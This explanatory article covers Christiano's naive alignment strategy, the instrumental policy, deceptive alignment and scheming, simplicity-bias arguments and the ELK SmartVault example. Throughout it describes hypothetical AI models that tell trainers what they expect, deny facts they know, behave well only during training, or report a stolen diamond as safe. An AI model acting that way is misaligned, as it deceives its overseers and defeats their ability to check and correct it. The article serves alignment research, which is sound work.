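# Christiano's naive alignment strategy and the hope that honesty generalizes

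## The training strategy and the two policies it could produce

The naive training strategy is a proposal for getting honest answers from an AI system that knows more than the people who train it. People train the system on questions they can answer reliably, and hope that it will also answer honestly where they cannot. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend), described the strategy under that name in June 2021. He also explained that it might fail because the system could learn to say whatever a person would say, which would score just as well in training but go wrong afterwards on questions that people cannot answer reliably.

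While leading alignment work at OpenAI, Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. He still has the worry behind his 2021 proposal. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called human feedback a stopgap because it rewards a model for a high score and does not teach it to help people.

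### The proposal

Christiano's example is an AI whose job is to make money for its owner. Suppose it buys a stock because it has inferred that executives of two companies have been in talks for a month, and it therefore expects a merger announcement soon. The owner profits but may not learn what the AI inferred. The owner would like to ask why Alice just sent a $1000 payment, or what Bob is thinking right now, and hear whatever the AI has worked out.

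An AI of this kind is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. In supervised learning, trainers give the network examples with approved answers. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the approved ones, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters step by step to lower it. Nobody writes the network's method by hand, and quite different methods can reach the same low loss. The trained network's world model is the part that represents what is happening in the world. Its policy is the rule it uses to get from a question to an answer.

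The strategy itself is short:

1. Train one network jointly on the task (making money, say) and on answering a wide range of questions about the world.
2. For the question-answering half, pick only questions that humans can answer reliably, and use their answers as the training set for ordinary supervised learning.
3. Ask the trained network everything else.

Trainers could also show the network pairs of answers and say which is better, keeping only the comparisons they feel sure of. The data would take a different form, but the strategy would be the same.

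Christiano wanted the AI to answer questions well using whatever it "knows" and uses to do the task well. He wanted it to report facts about the world, such as the merger and the talks, rather than explain why it bought the stock. This gives "knows" a fairly modest meaning, since the AI knows about the merger in the sense that the merger figures in the computation that made it buy.

Christiano wrote that the strategy was "not a novel idea" and that he had traditionally avoided it, largely because he feared that training would produce the wrong policy. He preferred iterated amplification and imitative generalization. In iterated amplification, people answer hard questions with help from AI systems, and their answers train the next system. In imitative generalization, the network learns only a world model, and people decide how to translate that model into human concepts. By 2021 he had come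 to think that imitative generalization would sometimes need a neural network to do the translating. Such a network brings back many of the difficulties of the naive strategy, so he could no longer set the strategy aside.

### Two policies, one score

Christiano named two policies that this training could produce.

The *intended policy* answers every question honestly, to the best of the model's ability. It translates what the world model represents into natural language. The hope is that a simple way to do this translation exists and that gradient descent will find it.

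The *instrumental policy* gives whatever answer gets the lowest loss. When the loss measures distance from human answers, this amounts to predicting what a human would say. Christiano deliberately defined the policy more broadly than that, because trainers might use a different loss, and a policy could game that one too. The policy is called instrumental because it gives good answers only when they help it get a low loss.

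An example Christiano used a month earlier, in May 2021, shows how the two policies can give different answers. A network receives video of the last few days and answers questions about what will happen next. To make the training data, trainers take video up to some moment and have people answer questions about the period that followed. Suppose the world model is good enough to predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. In the table below, the train question and the blackmail are Christiano's, and the other details are added for illustration.

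| Question | What the world model represents | What the human believes | Intended policy | Instrumental policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Alice take the train home tonight? | She will | She will | Yes | Yes |
| Will Alice go to the office tomorrow? | She will stay at home | She will stay at home | No | No |
| Will anyone blackmail Alice tomorrow? | A visitor will blackmail her and make it look like a social call | A friend will pay her a visit | Yes | No |

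Only the first two rows are fit for the training set, because the trainers can trust the human answer only in those rows. Here *h(q)* is the answer a human would give to question *q*, and *b(q)* is the answer that the network's world model supports, put into plain words. The intended policy outputs *b(q)* and the instrumental policy, in this simple case, outputs *h(q)*. If the world model is accurate and the trainers have chosen their questions well, *h(q)* = *b(q)* for every question in the training set. The two policies then have exactly the same loss, so the trainers can't tell from the training scores which one they have. Which policy they get depends on other factors, such as how easily a network can represent each one and how many mistakes the human answers contain.

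The policies also share most of their components, since both need a world model that predicts what will happen to Alice. The intended policy adds a translation from that model into language, while the instrumental policy adds knowledge of how the training data was produced and uses the same world model to predict what the people producing that data would write down. So a network with the instrumental policy may represent the blackmail in detail and still answer "no".

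When it is unclear whether something counts as blackmail, Christiano would accept a conversation that lets a person reasonably judge, instead of a clear "yes" from the intended policy.

### M, M\* and BAD

The term "instrumental policy" dates from the previous year, when *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) divided what a model knows into two kinds. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that provides checkable information also provides it. Christiano called this second route transfer. For instance, a model that predicts the next day correctly may also predict the next year correctly. Everything else is inaccessible. Accessible information includes what Alice will say, what a bank statement shows, and what appears on a computer screen. Inaccessible information probably includes what Alice is thinking, how much money the account holder really has,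 and whether someone has compromised the computer.

The naive strategy depends on transfer, which Christiano considered "kind of dicey" in 2020 even for long-range predictions. One reader objected that the definition was too generous, since a model might transfer by giving false answers to the questions nobody can check. Christiano replied that wrong answers don't count, so the weight of Neptune is accessible only if the model ends up reporting it correctly. The reader then pointed out that people who can't check an answer can't tell a correct transfer from an incorrect one, so they gain little from it. That seems right, and it applies to the third row of the table.

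The 2020 essay's argument uses three models. The first, M, reports only accessible facts. It draws on extensive knowledge of Alice to predict what she will say, but it does not report whether she is happy. The second, M\*, is the one people want. It uses all of M's machinery and also explains what is going on in Alice's head. M\* must be somewhat more complex than M, because if the simplest model already described Alice's thoughts, those thoughts would by definition be accessible. Training therefore has to penalise M relative to M\*.

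That looks easy at first. M does not describe Alice's thoughts or make up credible stories about them, because either would take extra machinery. So the trainers can require correct answers to the questions they can check, and plausible, mutually consistent answers to the rest. M\* meets the second requirement, but M does not.

Unfortunately a third model meets it as well. Whatever checks the trainers devise, they must combine them into a loss *L(x, y)*, a score for giving answer *y* to input *x*. The trainers compute this score themselves, so its values are accessible, and M is by assumption good at predicting accessible things. That makes it natural to learn the policy

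BAD(*x*) = the answer *y* for which *L(x, y)* is lowest.

BAD responds to a question Q by predicting which answer would most please the trainer. For example, if asked whether Alice is happy, M\* translates its model of her psychology into words, while BAD predicts which reply would sound most believable.

Adding a plausibility check does not rule BAD out, because the check becomes another term in *L*, and BAD picks the answer that does best on all the terms together. Consistency checks are a little harder to pass. If the trainers also ask whether Alice has been sleeping badly and penalise contradictions, BAD's answers must be consistent with one another. Christiano granted that consistency checks and very large spaces of possible answers complicate the argument, and that humans are not very good liars, but he thought the basic idea "pretty solid". A model that predicts accessible information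 well can become one that passes whatever checks the trainers can run.

The strength of this argument depends on how capable M is. If M is weak, it understands the loss function poorly, and BAD may score much worse than M\*. Once M understands a lot about the world and its own training, BAD should do at least as well as M\*, since it can report its best estimate wherever honesty scores best. BAD does strictly better if the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to the trainers, and the two tie if it never does. Christiano called the argument informal and thought there was a reasonable chance of finding a solution in one of its gaps.

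The 2020 scheme scores answers to uncheckable questions for plausibility, whereas the 2021 strategy never scores them. Under the 2021 strategy, an instrumental policy therefore learns only from checkable questions, and must extend to the others by giving the answer that would get the lowest loss if the trainers were scoring it. This is not a large step for a network that has learnt to predict human answers, because it can make that prediction for any question, including ones where the human is wrong.

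### Neither ignorance nor a plot

An honest system can still be wrong. If the money-making AI has no idea that a merger is coming and its owner asks about one, the intended policy would answer "I don't expect a merger", which is false but reflects the model's best knowledge. Under the instrumental policy, the AI buys the stock because of the merger and then denies that one is coming. More capability tends to reduce honest mistakes, but it may do nothing to prevent these false denials, since a better world model also makes for better predictions of what people will believe.

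As Christiano said, the instrumental policy is closer to what researchers call deceptive alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced that idea for a learned model that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. Its toy example is an agent on a three-by-three grid. The trainers want the agent in corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs, of which only the first two are training. If the agent goes to B on the first run, the training procedure changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, the procedure leaves its objective alone, and it reaches B in the other three. An agent that understands this will behave well in training and pursue its own objective afterwards.

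*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must have an objective that extends across changes to its parameters, understand that training selects for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end at some point. The instrumental policy needs some grasp of what training rewards, but no long-term objective and no expectation that training will end. Christiano said that his concept makes sense without any definition of alignment or of optimizers. He also said that he was often thinking of models "intrinsically motivated" to game the loss, rather than models that game it to gain influence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a deceptively aligned system as one that knows its long-horizon goal differs from what people want and deliberately disempowers them to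 achieve it. A network that tells Alice's friends what they already believe about her visitor need not have such a goal or be trying to disempower anyone.

Later writers have drawn a similar distinction for AI systems in general. *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates AIs that value reward for its own sake from "schemers", which seek reward in training as a means to power later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) suggests why the first kind might be more likely. A schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, which is to seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal, and that condition may disappear if training never exercises it. If so, Christiano emphasized the more probable case in 2021, though Redwood Research is far from certain that either kind will arise.

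Readers now often call a policy that predicts human answers a "human simulator". The June 2021 post does not use that name, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced six months later.

### Whether a "real answer" exists

One reader of Christiano's May 2021 post doubted that the two policies differ. Christiano referred to "the real answer" to a question but gave no way to tell real answers from fake ones. The reader suspected that there are no real answers in the required sense, only answers that are more or less useful for some purpose. On this view, any "real" answer would ultimately be a human answer because humans set up the training, so both policies would imitate people, one directly and the other indirectly.

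Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but he didn't think one was needed to distinguish it from "imitate what a human would say". Everyone grants that people can be mistaken or manipulated, so the two policies differ. In his example, a model reports that no one entered a data centre, when in fact someone got in, took control of the drives that held the surveillance logs and altered them to leave no trace. If that answer plays a critical part in a catastrophe, it makes sense to call it wrong, ask what mechanism produced it, and look for a training method without that mechanism. Christiano treated only two things as fundamental, training algorithms that people can run and concrete stories of how those algorithms lead to bad outcomes, and he used "honest" as a heuristic for finding such stories.

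The reader was not fully satisfied, because "No one entered the data centre" might be a reasonable reply to a question about a security breach even if an authorised employee had walked in. The meaning of words like "no one" changes with context, and the reader expected the distinction between the policies to blur where it does, but accepted that the distinction could still rule out plainly wrong answers.

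The reader's objection about employees is reasonable, but it does not apply to the altered logs. There, the human answer is based on forged evidence and the model's prediction accounts for the forgery, so the two differ however "no one" is interpreted. The objection is a bigger problem for training honesty directly. Trainers can't write "honest" into a loss function without a definition that covers the unclear cases, so they have to use examples where they already trust the human answer, and the two policies agree on those examples.

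## Why training might favour predicting human answers, and Christiano's attempted repair

When two policies score the same on the training questions, which one training produces depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others. In May 2021 Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. It may be simpler than the intended policy, and it will fit the data better if the human answers contain mistakes. He also sketched a three-step repair, which he described as very much work in progress.

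### Reusing the model of humans

The argument about simplicity has five premises:

1. Both policies need the same world model.
2. If that world model is good enough, it already predicts what people do and represents a lot about the training process.
3. The instrumental policy therefore needs only a pointer to one part of the world model, the part that represents what gets written in the training set.
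4. The intended policy needs rules for translating the world model into natural language. The obvious way to supply them is to encode what words mean, and much of that information cannot be compressed.
5. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, training tends to find the one with the shortest description.

Description length is measured in bits. One bit settles one yes-or-no choice, so a description of *b* bits picks out one possibility among 2^*b*. Under a simplicity prior, a solution that takes *b* bits to describe has a probability of about 2^−*b* before any data arrive.

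In Christiano's illustrative numbers, the world model takes a trillion bits, the instrumental policy adds 1,000, and the intended policy adds 10,000. The 9,000-bit gap is less than a hundred-millionth of the total, but both policies need the world model, so its bits cancel out when the two are compared. That leaves the instrumental policy ahead by a factor of 2^9,000, a number with more than 2,700 digits.

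One reader doubted that "spending bits" means anything for gradient descent, which moves through the parameters in small steps and can't jump between programs on a list. Christiano's working assumption was that training behaves roughly like fitting the data with a penalty on the squared distance between the final parameters and the starting ones. That penalty is mathematically equivalent to a bell-curve prior over parameters, and the number of bits a solution uses measures how improbable it is under that prior.

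In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether real networks prefer short descriptions. They studied small networks that learn rules assigning 0 or 1 to each of 128 inputs. There are about 3 × 10^38 such rules. When the researchers set a network's parameters at random, the chance of getting a particular rule fell roughly as 2^−*K*, where *K* is the rule's estimated description length. They then trained networks on half the inputs. The networks predicted the other half well when the rule was simple, while a learner that picked at random among all the rules fitting the first half did no better than chance. In one type of network, much larger starting weights weakened the preference for simple rules and made predictions of those rules worse, so the strength of the preference depends on the set-up. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*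 (2026) describes a strong skew towards simple functions as a recurring theme of recent work.

Other evidence counts against the premise. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, trained networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. With the usual penalties on parameters, or none, the networks learned approximations. Training moved networks away from a perfect solution even when they started there. It favoured perfect solutions only when the training objective explicitly included description length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that objectives of this kind exist in theory for transformers, the design behind current language models, but that optimising them may be hard. Ordinary training seems to favour simple solutions without specifically optimising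 for the simplest one.

None of these experiments compares the complexity of pointing to a human model with that of translating a world model, and it is far from obvious which is greater. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the repair with Christiano, questioned the fourth premise in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). A world model that includes people must already contain a lot of information about language, and the intended policy could reuse that too. Hubinger thought it very plausible that this would remove the whole difference in complexity, but he described two cases where it would not. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract the meaning of words from it. And if it represents how people reason in language, mistakes included, the simplest way to reuse that part is to copy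 the mistakes as well, which gives the instrumental policy again. He then assumed that the difference was real so that he could study the repair.

Christiano and colleagues later considered the opposite intuition, that honesty could be simpler than predicting human answers. A policy that predicts human answers needs the whole human model, including the relationships among its concepts, while honest translation only has to specify how each concept appears in the AI's world model. Their counterexample was a very large world model, because the translation may keep growing with the world model while the human model stays the same size. The intuition also depends on the assumption that the human model adds complexity, whereas Christiano's second premise is that the AI already has one.

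The length of a policy's description also depends on earlier training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) suggests that pretraining, the first round of training on broad data, shortens the description of complex solutions because the network has already absorbed some of the structure they need. A model pretrained on human writing has probably learnt a good deal about what words mean and what people tend to write, so pretraining could shorten the description of either policy.

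### Mistakes in the human answers

Christiano also argued that errors in the training data favour the instrumental policy, whichever policy is simpler. People sometimes give wrong answers to questions the trainers expected them to get right. If the world model represents both the truth and the reason for the mistake, the instrumental policy reproduces the mistake and scores higher than the intended policy, which gives the true answer. If the trainers keep collecting data and do nothing clever about errors, Christiano expected training to converge on the instrumental policy no matter how good the inductive bias is.

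Some arithmetic shows why, with numbers chosen only for illustration. Suppose Christiano's gap ran the other way, so that honesty began with a 9,000-bit advantage. Suppose too that each mistaken answer in the training set costs the intended policy 5 bits more than the instrumental policy. This means that the intended policy gives the recorded answer 1/32 of the probability that the instrumental policy gives it. After *k* mistakes the remaining advantage is

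9,000 − 5*k* bits,

which reaches zero at *k* = 1,800. If people get one answer in a thousand wrong, 1.8 million questions are enough. The head start is a fixed amount, but the cost of errors grows with the dataset. Only predictable errors count towards the 1,800, because neither policy gains from a slip that the model can't foresee.

Marty and colleagues observed a similar switch in networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image also carried a watermark that helped to predict its label in the training data, but using the watermarks meant memorising many patterns. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on the digit's shape, a simpler rule that would also work outside the training data. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which fitted the labels better. To predict the switch, the researchers added the length of a rule's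 description to the number of examples times the extra length the rule required per example, the same trade-off as in the arithmetic above. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments. The result supports the form of Christiano's argument, but a watermark is much easier to learn than a person's habits of error, so it leaves open how much data a real question-answering model would need.

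### Step one: two heads that must agree

Christiano's repair starts with the complexity of the intended policy. He thought this policy specified correct language use twice, first in a world model containing people who use language correctly and again in the translation rules. He wanted training to specify the language once and to infer much of the human model from that specification.

His network has two answering heads, which are separate output sections attached to one world model. One head translates honestly and the other predicts what a human would say. The trainers collect questions on which they believe that the two heads should agree. The learning process then works as if it filled in the network in two stages:

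1. It draws both heads at random, along with part of the world model, but no facts about how humans answer questions.
2. It draws the rest of the world model, including those facts, over and over until the two heads agree on the training set.

The failed draws in stage two add nothing to the cost. If a fraction *p* of the possible draws would pass the test, the agreement condition saves log₂(1/*p*) bits. Christiano supposed that a randomly drawn human model would use language correctly with a probability of 2^−10,000, the same as for a randomly drawn set of translation rules. Agreement then saves 10,000 bits. With half the world model in each stage, the total is

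(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

That equals the cost of the instrumental policy alone. Without the agreement condition, the network with two heads would cost N + 11,000.

Training that simply favoured short descriptions would have trouble finding this saving, because the trained network would have to search for a matching human model every time it answered a question. Christiano's scheme moves that search into training. Nobody could run the repeated draws literally, so he proposed approximating them with alternating steps of gradient descent, similar to the training of generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete.

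One reader immediately objected that the two heads might become identical. Christiano had already noted that training can always make the heads agree by turning one into a copy of the other. He therefore expected the condition, at best, to recover the bits spent on the honest head, which would remove the bias against honesty without creating one in its favour.

Another reader argued to Hubinger that drawing two heads that must match is the same as drawing one head and copying it. Hubinger replied that stage one can fix the heads as two different functions and leave the human model unspecified. Stage two can then make the heads agree only by specifying a human who answers correctly. This explains how the honest design could work, but it doesn't exclude a stage one in which both heads predict human answers. Those heads agree automatically, so the matching requirement saves no bits, but this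 design also needs about N + 1,000 bits, the same as the honest one.

Hubinger also found dishonest designs that beat the honest one rather than tie with it. Stage one can impose any condition on stage two, not just agreement between the heads, and the only bits this adds are those needed to state the condition. A dishonest network could leave its whole world model to stage two and require that model to predict one part of each training input from the rest. This condition is short to state and very hard to meet by chance, so it saves a great many bits. An honest network could impose it too, but meeting it might already force stage two to contain most of the knowledge of language. Requiring the heads to agree would then save few additional bits, and the honest network would still need bits to specify its translation rules.

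To block this move, he required the heads to agree on all possible inputs instead of only those in the dataset. The heads should differ where people are mistaken, so this version needs a check on whether the human should understand the question. That check creates a new loophole, which he called "rocks for brains". If stage two supplies a human who understands nothing, the heads never have to agree and the saving disappears. Stage two could also supply a human who avoids complicated situations, such as living for a million years, so that the network doesn't have to represent what anyone would do in them. He judged the trick with the training inputs essentially fatal to the original version and "rocks for brains" essentially fatal to the revised one. He suggested requiring agreement only on basic facts, if someone could define "basic" without referring to the human model.

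Another problem is that the sum above works only if the human model is in stage two, whereas a penalty on squared distance is smallest when every change is spread evenly over both stages. Hubinger had no satisfactory answer, though he thought that networks that can grow, with a penalty proportional to their size, might avoid the problem.

### Step two: a more careful way of labelling

Even if step one works, it leaves several solutions about equally likely. Adding specially labelled training examples about blackmail, which is many people's first thought, would not settle which one the network learns. The network can still learn to predict whatever process the trainers used to make the labels, and the trainers cannot correctly label examples that their own best process gets wrong.

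Christiano's version uses two processes for answering questions. In the simple one, a person in the situation answers. In the careful one, the trainers gather camera footage, answers from many people and computer records, and work out the truth with help from other AI systems. They build a small dataset on which the simple process is right, and a large one that adds some cases where the careful process has revealed an error in the simple one. He suggested making the large dataset about a tenth larger than the small one. The main head must fit the large dataset, while the two heads need to agree only on the small one.

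He supposed that predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits, predicting the careful process takes 2,000 and answering honestly takes 10,000. The main combinations then compare as follows.

| Main head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts careful process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
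| Predicts careful process | Predicts careful process | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts careful process | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts careful process | Predicts simple process | At least 2,000 | At most 1,000, by assumption | At least N + 1,000 |
| Predicts simple process | Any | | | Does not fit the large dataset |

The first row is the one Christiano wanted, and it beats the next three by 1,000 bits. He called the assumptions behind it "somewhat-heroic". The small dataset must be rich enough to determine all 10,000 bits of correct language use. The careful process must be right throughout the large dataset, and it must be harder to predict than the simple process. He hoped that using AI helpers would make it harder to predict, because a network can't easily simulate others as large as itself. His biggest worry here was that predicting the simple process might need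 equally complicated tricks.

The last two entries in the fifth row rest on another assumption, that the careful process usually gives the same answer as the simple one, so agreement between them is unsurprising and saves few bits. If agreement were rarer than Christiano supposed, a network that predicts the careful process could need the fewest bits of all.

A reader of Hubinger's post doubted that the small dataset could be rich enough. Trainers can be confident about how many chairs are in a room, but much less confident about which of two true answers to an open question is more useful. A dataset limited to questions like the first might teach a network to put facts into words without teaching it which facts to mention. Christiano thought that once people had a reliable way to find out what the model believes, they could handle most questions of usefulness separately, for instance by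 having AI systems debate which answer is better. He added that bigger problems would probably make this whole family of approaches fail.

### Step three: judging only the clear cases

Both earlier steps assume that the honest answer always matches the label, and the arithmetic on mistakes shows that even a low error rate can be too high. Christiano did not expect perfect labels but aimed for ones that are never wrong in a way the model can recognise.

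Christiano gives the example of a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden behind something else, even on a second look at the video. If the model does not represent the hidden chair, the wrong label does no harm, because the intended policy gives the same wrong count. The label favours the instrumental policy only if the model represents both the chair and the reason people overlooked it.

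He therefore proposed to stop training the model to imitate human answers. Instead, trainers would compare pairs of the model's own answers and keep only the comparisons they felt sure of. Training would then go wrong only if the model gave a good answer and the trainers confidently judged it the worse of the two. Before deciding, they could ask the model how they might be mistaken, and its explanation would only need to be plausible enough to make them withhold judgement. They could also avoid collecting data while anyone was actively trying to deceive them.

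Comparisons also help with differences in wording. A reader of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) pointed out that a question usually has many correct answers in different words. A network trained to reproduce the human's exact words needs a good understanding of how that person thinks, which favours the instrumental policy even when the human is right. Christiano agreed that something clever was necessary and offered the clear comparisons, but said they still had many problems and he didn't know whether those could be solved.

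A model could also invent elaborate stories about why the trainers are wrong. Clear comparisons would not penalise this as long as the stories sounded plausible. Christiano's answer was that the comparisons would not reward it either, so the outcome would depend on the inductive bias, which steps one and two were supposed to have made favourable to honesty. Step three therefore can't make up for a failure of those steps.

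By June he had said of the repair, "I don't think I succeeded." He remained reasonably optimistic that some approach could deal with both reuse and label errors, but he now saw many other ways the naive strategy could fail. He described one in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. A successful repair might only give the answers of an idealised human, who reasons perfectly but still with human concepts, and so leave out what only the AI understands.

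That December, Christiano and colleagues returned to the idea behind step one in another form, and considered penalising any question-answering method that would work with many different world models. The penalty would favour honest translation, which depends on the details of one particular world model, over predicting a human's reaction, which depends only on what the human will see. They then found that a dishonest network could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the world model it expects and answering nonsensically if it is paired with any other. It would then work with only one world model, and the addition would be small if that model has a short description. Hubinger's attacks also let a dishonest network benefit from the test by adding a simple condition.

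### Hiding information about humans

A different approach is to keep the AI from learning much about people or its own training. Without a human model to reuse, the instrumental policy loses its advantage in simplicity. Christiano accepted that this would break his argument about reuse, but gave three reasons for seeking a different solution.

Information about people is hard to keep out. An observer can learn something from a building, a tool or a piece of software about how its makers think and which concepts come naturally to them. The network could use such clues to predict human answers, and training might then produce something between the two policies. Christiano thought moderate leakage might be harmless but was uncomfortable relying on that. The problem is harder for a language model because its pretraining data is largely human writing.

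The question-answering data also contain information about how people see the world. A network could learn from them to predict what a human would conclude from a set of observations, even if developers kept information about humans out of the rest of its training.

His broadest concern was that safety would depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. He compared this to "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a computer system by concealing how it works. He hoped instead to add AI systems to the training process, as in step two, so that it would be too complex for a network to predict. As the network improves, more capable helpers can make the process harder to predict, whereas a hidden fact gives no protection once the network has worked it out. He said he might return to hiding information if the other approaches failed.

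## The human simulator and the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report

The arguments about reuse and label errors concern an AI that already contains a detailed model of people. In a follow-up post, Christiano described a third way that training could go wrong, which applies even if the AI has no other use for such a model. An AI may describe the world in concepts that people lack, so it must translate them into human concepts to answer a question in words. The simplest translation may rely on what a camera would show. An AI that translates this way gives wrong answers whenever the camera is misleading.

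### Translating through the camera

Christiano's formal version gives the human's world model four parts, W = (S, P, Ω, O):

- S is the set of possible histories of the world, such as all the ways that solid objects could move around a room.
- P is a probability distribution over those histories.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O gives the observation that each history would produce.

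The AI's model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), has the same form and covers the same videos, but its histories may describe the world using different concepts. The human thinks of solid objects, while the AI may represent small parts that can move from one object to another. It may also classify plants without a "tree" category.

The intended map, c, takes each AI history to the human history that describes the same events. It might group parts into objects, for instance, so that the AI can say how many trees are in a garden. Answer(q, p) is the answer to question q for someone who assigns probabilities p to the possible histories. After a video ω, the honest policy works out what probably happened in the AI's own terms, translates the result with c, and then answers:

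IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

An idealised human works from the same video with the human model:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

An AI that gives HumanAnswer is in effect using an indirect map, c\*. It starts from one of its own histories, predicts the video, and adopts whatever a human would believe after watching it:

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

Christiano's example is a video of a cat in a room. In REAL the cat is there, and in FAKE someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. REAL′ and FAKE′ are the same two situations in the AI's model.

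| AI's history | Intended map c | Indirect map c\* |
|---|---|---|
| REAL′ | REAL | REAL |
| FAKE′ | FAKE | REAL |

Suppose that, before watching the video, the human thinks a real cat is 1,000 times as likely as a hacked camera, and that both explanations fit the video equally well as far as the human can tell. After watching, the human is about 99.9% sure that the cat is there. But the video also contains faint traces of the hack, which look like random noise to the human but make the AI 99% sure that the camera was hacked. HumanAnswer is then "yes" and IntendedAnswer is "almost certainly not".

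HumanAnswer requires only the two world models, while IntendedAnswer also requires c, which may be very complicated. Christiano's three-step repair was meant to cancel this kind of disadvantage by using the honest answers to help specify the human model, but here the dishonest network can do something similar. The honest network specifies the AI's world model without the human, adds c and the meanings of words, and fills in the human so that the two answering heads agree. The dishonest network omits c and fills in both the human and the human's world model W, so that the heads agree and W is consistent with W′. Agreement saves bits for both networks, so which one is simpler depends on whether c takes more bits to specify than W does given W′. Christiano thought W could easily take fewer bits. People arrive at their picture of the world roughly by looking for simple models that predict well,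 and a simplicity prior favours such models anyway, but he saw no similar reason for c to be short.

Christiano was not very confident in this argument. The map c might be simple, or specifying it might be a compact way of specifying W. He also did not believe that human thinking works like the formal model, which he meant to illustrate a difficulty that more realistic cases would share.

Even IntendedAnswer leaves out anything people have no concept for. If an AI's plan relied on tiny machines that could overpower humanity, a translation into human concepts might omit them. Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem. He came to think it was probably manageable, because such machines matter only if they have effects that people understand. He therefore concentrated on misleading observations.

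### The SmartVault

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues published a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report information it has but its trainers cannot check. The report's central example is a misleading camera. An AI controls the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A neural network called the predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

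Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both would produce the same reassuring video. But the predictor must somehow represent the trick, or it could not have predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft.

The trainers therefore add a reporter, a second output section that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Christiano and colleagues first considered training it with the naive strategy. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and any tampering is obvious. People label these cases, and the trainers hope the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger AI is in control.

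To show how this could fail, the authors supposed that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which, and it allows someone who knows a few of the values to calculate probabilities for the rest. Two reporters then fit the training data:

- The *direct translator* reads the predictor's variables and converts them into human ones. The human might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks which human description covers it.
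- The *human simulator* reads only the video and the actions. It then works out what a human who saw them would believe, using the human's Bayes net.

Both reporters answer every question in the training set correctly, so they have the same loss. When a stronger AI hides a theft from the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. The human simulator's answers make the search for plans dangerous, because a plan that fools the camera gets the same approval as one that protects the diamond.

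The direct translator is the intended policy here, but the human simulator is narrower than the instrumental policy. The two give the same answers when trained on ordinary human labels, but can differ if the trainers change the loss, for instance by comparing answers across many videos. A human simulator may report tampering in one video and miss it in a nearly identical one where the signs are slightly fainter, and the trainers could penalise that inconsistency. An instrumental policy would then give the set of answers that best passes the comparison, which Christiano and colleagues called the "look consistent game". A method that rules out the human simulator may therefore not rule out the instrumental policy.

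### Why one counterexample is enough

Christiano and colleagues described their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail. The builder then says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may object that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would favour the good reporter. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

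The breaker's world can be unlikely, as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible. The breaker also has to show a clear failure, in which the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer that it knows is wrong. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake qualifies, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is theft.

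One objection is that these cases may never arise. Real networks are much messier than Bayes nets, and a strategy that fails in a contrived world may work well on every system that anyone builds. Eliciting Latent Knowledge replies that a method that works on messy predictors should also work on a simple one, and that messiness would probably make honest reporting harder. It also warns that a strategy suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find a replacement. Furthermore, testing many strategies on paper takes no longer than running one experiment.

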